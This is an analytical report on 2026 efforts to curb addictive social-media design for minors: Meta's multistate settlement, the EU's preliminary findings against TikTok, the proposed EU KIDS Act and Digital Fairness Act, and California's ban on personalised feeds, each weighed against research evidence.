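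In 2025 another appeals court allowed most of an earlier California law on minors' feeds to take effect, but blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes. Interface features such as like counts can therefore be treated as speech.

Focusing on design also has a legal advantage in Europe. Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that member states have traditionally been responsible for protecting children from particular content, as part of cultural policy. The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2026, deals almost entirely with how services work, so the Commission can base it on the EU's power to regulate the single market.

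### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026 the states' case against Meta went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California. The two sides settled on 26 August, a day after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified. ABC7 Los Angeles reports that 52 attorneys general joined the agreement and that Meta would pay up to $18 billion over ten years without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement still needed court approval when announced.

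Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). The total of about $18 billion also includes a separate agreement with Texas, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). That leaves roughly $0.9 billion for Texas. New Mexico and Florida are not part of either agreement. Spread over ten years, the total is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue a year, so the changes to its apps may matter more than the money.

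The main change is a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which only a parent can lift. This limits exposure without changing what the system optimises for. Earlier results suggest that a limit's effect depends on its design. TikTok's time-limit tool hardly changed teenagers' use, while the limits that adults chose for themselves in *Digital Addiction* had a much larger effect. Meta's limit should be harder to ignore than TikTok's, but teenagers in TikTok's test averaged about 108 minutes a day, so someone with average use would not reach two hours on a typical day. If parents leave the limit on, it would mostly affect heavy users, who are also the most likely to have problems.

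Teenagers can also move to another app. In *Digital Addiction*, about half the time that people saved went to other apps on their phones. Holt (2026), in *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit*, reports that Meta called on YouTube and TikTok to join it in setting time limits for teenagers. Meta has a commercial reason to want this, but shared limits would also be more effective. If most of a teenager's friends have the same limit on every major app, a teenager who logs off is no longer the only one missing out.

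Meta will also stop showing young users how many likes or reactions posts receive. The evidence for this change is poor. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Instagram saw no change in overall measures of wellbeing in an internal test of hidden like counts. The ranking system can also still use likes even if users can't see the totals.

Young users will also be able to choose a non-personalised feed. If that feed shows the newest posts first, it won't rank them by engagement, and the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram suggests that people would spend less time on it. But the researchers assigned people to chronological feeds, while Meta's users will have to choose one, and few people use such controls.

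### The EU's case against TikTok's interface

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, including those from recommender systems, and to take effective measures against them. The European Commission enforces these duties and opened an investigation of TikTok in February 2024.

The European Commission's press release *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender as addictive features. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission called TikTok's screen-time tools "easy to dismiss" and said its parental controls demanded extra time and skill from parents.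 The Commission's possible remedies include switching off or limiting addictive features over time, enforcing screen-time breaks, including at night, and changing the recommender.

TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that it would challenge them by every means available.

TikTok's test supports the Commission's criticism of the screen-time tools. The evidence for the remedies varies. Turning off autoplay reduced viewing in a small experiment on Netflix, but there is little evidence that removing infinite scroll makes people stop sooner. Sending fewer notifications eventually increased Facebook use, which may mean that users were more satisfied but would not help a regulator trying to reduce time spent. Breaks have better support. In the Danish trial, prompts that interrupted young people as they opened an app halved their likelihood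 of using social media during school hours. Enforced breaks mid-session would work differently, though, and may be less welcome.

### The EU's case against viewing time

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings about TikTok's recommender itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes how interacting with one kind of video leads the feed to recommend more of the same, and says this can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The evidence is mostly against the separate claim that such "rabbit holes" make people's views more extreme.

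*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the European Commission wants TikTok to choose videos based on what users say they want, instead of inferring it from viewing time and similar behaviour. Officials said they knew of no regulator that had taken such action against engagement-based recommendations before. They deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because the harm they alleged came from repetition. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and also reviewed TikTok's internal documents. They kept their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the results.

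TikTok already tries to break up runs of similar videos, which it calls dispersion. The Commission considers this ineffective, and says that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. TikTok's formula isn't public, but the penalties X applies to repeated posts by the same author show how dispersion could fall short. Suppose a system reduces the second video on a theme to 62.5% of its original score and the third to 43.75%. If videos about sadness start with twice the score of anything else, the user sees two before another subject appears. If they start with three times the score, the third also ranks above every other subject, with a score of 1.31 against 1.

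The amount of repetition the system tolerates is therefore crucial, but TikTok's 2025 risk assessment does not give this figure, as Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* TikTok lowered its risk rating from "Medium-High" to "Medium" after safeguards, partly because of how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether it works. Isola argues that TikTok should measure how often, and for how long, users still receive harmful sequences.

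TikTok may already have better evidence. According to an internal review that Bloomberg reported, the company used about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing this group with other users could show whether the changes worked. But the group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide at 16, in February 2022, after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death shows the ethical problem with withholding a safety measure from children to test it, although it doesn't show what the changes would have prevented.

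TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The company can examine the Commission's evidence and respond before any final decision. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its global annual revenue. It has not yet decided whether to do so or exactly how TikTok would have to change its ranking, and the company could challenge a final decision in the EU's courts.

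### What counts as an explicit preference?

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors had already distinguished implicit signals, such as clicks and scrolling, from explicit ones, such as survey answers and chosen preferences. They were the first regulatory framework to do so, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. The guidelines are not binding, but the KIDS Act would turn parts of them into law.

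For users under 18, Article 10 of the proposed EU KIDS Act would require recommenders to give primary weight to explicitly stated preferences and to turn off recommendations based on implicit engagement by default, according to *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026). Companies couldn't use personal data from outside the service, and would also have to evaluate their systems by quality, safety and mental health. They would have to avoid recommending content that becomes risky through repetition. Article 9 covers interface designs likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, including autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and notifications that prompt them to return, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026).

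Changing the metric addresses the proxy problem more directly than a time limit does, but survey answers are scarce. On Kuaishou, at most one view in 10,000 produces one. At that rate, a teenager who watches 200 short videos a day would give one answer every 50 days, while the platform would record 10,000 viewing times. Platforms could ask more often or let people choose topics when they sign up, but they can't use a list of topics to tell a good cooking video from a bad one.

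Few users answer surveys, so companies usually predict the answers from behaviour, as Facebook does for short videos. A rule against implicit signals could forbid this method, even though the method is meant to satisfy users' stated preferences. If the rule allowed it, regulators would have to check whether the predictions match users' answers or only reproduce the old engagement ranking.

Deliberate actions don't always express approval either, as the replies on X showed. Following users' explicit preferences won't prevent every harmful sequence of recommendations, because someone with an eating disorder may ask for more diet videos. That is a good reason for Article 10 to limit repeated exposure separately.

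### An off switch in the Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The Act would apply to adults as well as children. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), it and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

EU consumer law protects people's "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy something. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposed Act clarifies that continuing to use a service is also such a decision. A company could then distort a consumer's choice without selling them anything, by keeping them scrolling when they would otherwise have stopped. This is close to the problem in the two-system model, where a longer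 session may not be a better one.

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. Companies would mainly have to let users turn them off. Domínguez de Olazábal writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the Commission considered turning them off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it could disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, compares the result to cookie banners, which leave people to protect themselves through repeated and often confusing choices.

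Meta's figures on hidden like counts support this criticism, because far more people used the setting when it was on by default. An off switch for autoplay could help the few who use it but leave everyone else's viewing unchanged. The Commission's concern about the consumer experience has some basis, though, because people in the Netflix experiment disagreed about whether autoplay's convenience was worth its effects. Companies could instead ask each user to choose, with neither option selected in advance. This would also show how many people want the feature when they plan ahead.

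Among people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation, 58% wanted such features to require an opt-in. People who answer consultations are not a representative sample, and this figure excludes anyone who opposed action. The Commission estimates that its whole proposal, which covers many practices besides addictive design, could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or about €30 per EU resident. This estimate includes the value of lost time.

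EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some breaches, and that the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments had taken a position by mid-November, so the off switch could still be changed to a setting that is off by default.

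### Feeds without personal ranking

California has gone further for younger users than the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling but leaves users to choose it. Stanciuc (2026), in *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*, reports that on 10 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package of 13 bills that bans autoplay and feeds ranked on a young person's own history and profile.

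The closest evidence on a ban for short-video apps is Kalra's experiment in India. Showing users random posts reduced both their exposure to posts attacking minorities and their use of the platform. A ban could do the same, but young people probably value some of the time they would lose.

A non-personalised feed can still rank by engagement, for example by showing every teenager the videos that get the most clicks or viewing time across the service. That would stop the feed from narrowing to one user's anxieties, but creators would still have a reason to make clickbait. A chronological feed doesn't rank clickbait higher, but it favours accounts that post often and gives people little to watch if they follow few accounts.

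Australia is consulting on a less restrictive measure, which would make platforms prompt users to switch ranking off. Prompts tend to increase the use of controls, so far more people could switch it off than if the setting were buried in a menu. But ranking would stay on for anyone who ignored the prompt. It might also still have some influence on those who switched it off. On X, people who did so still followed the accounts that ranking had led them to.
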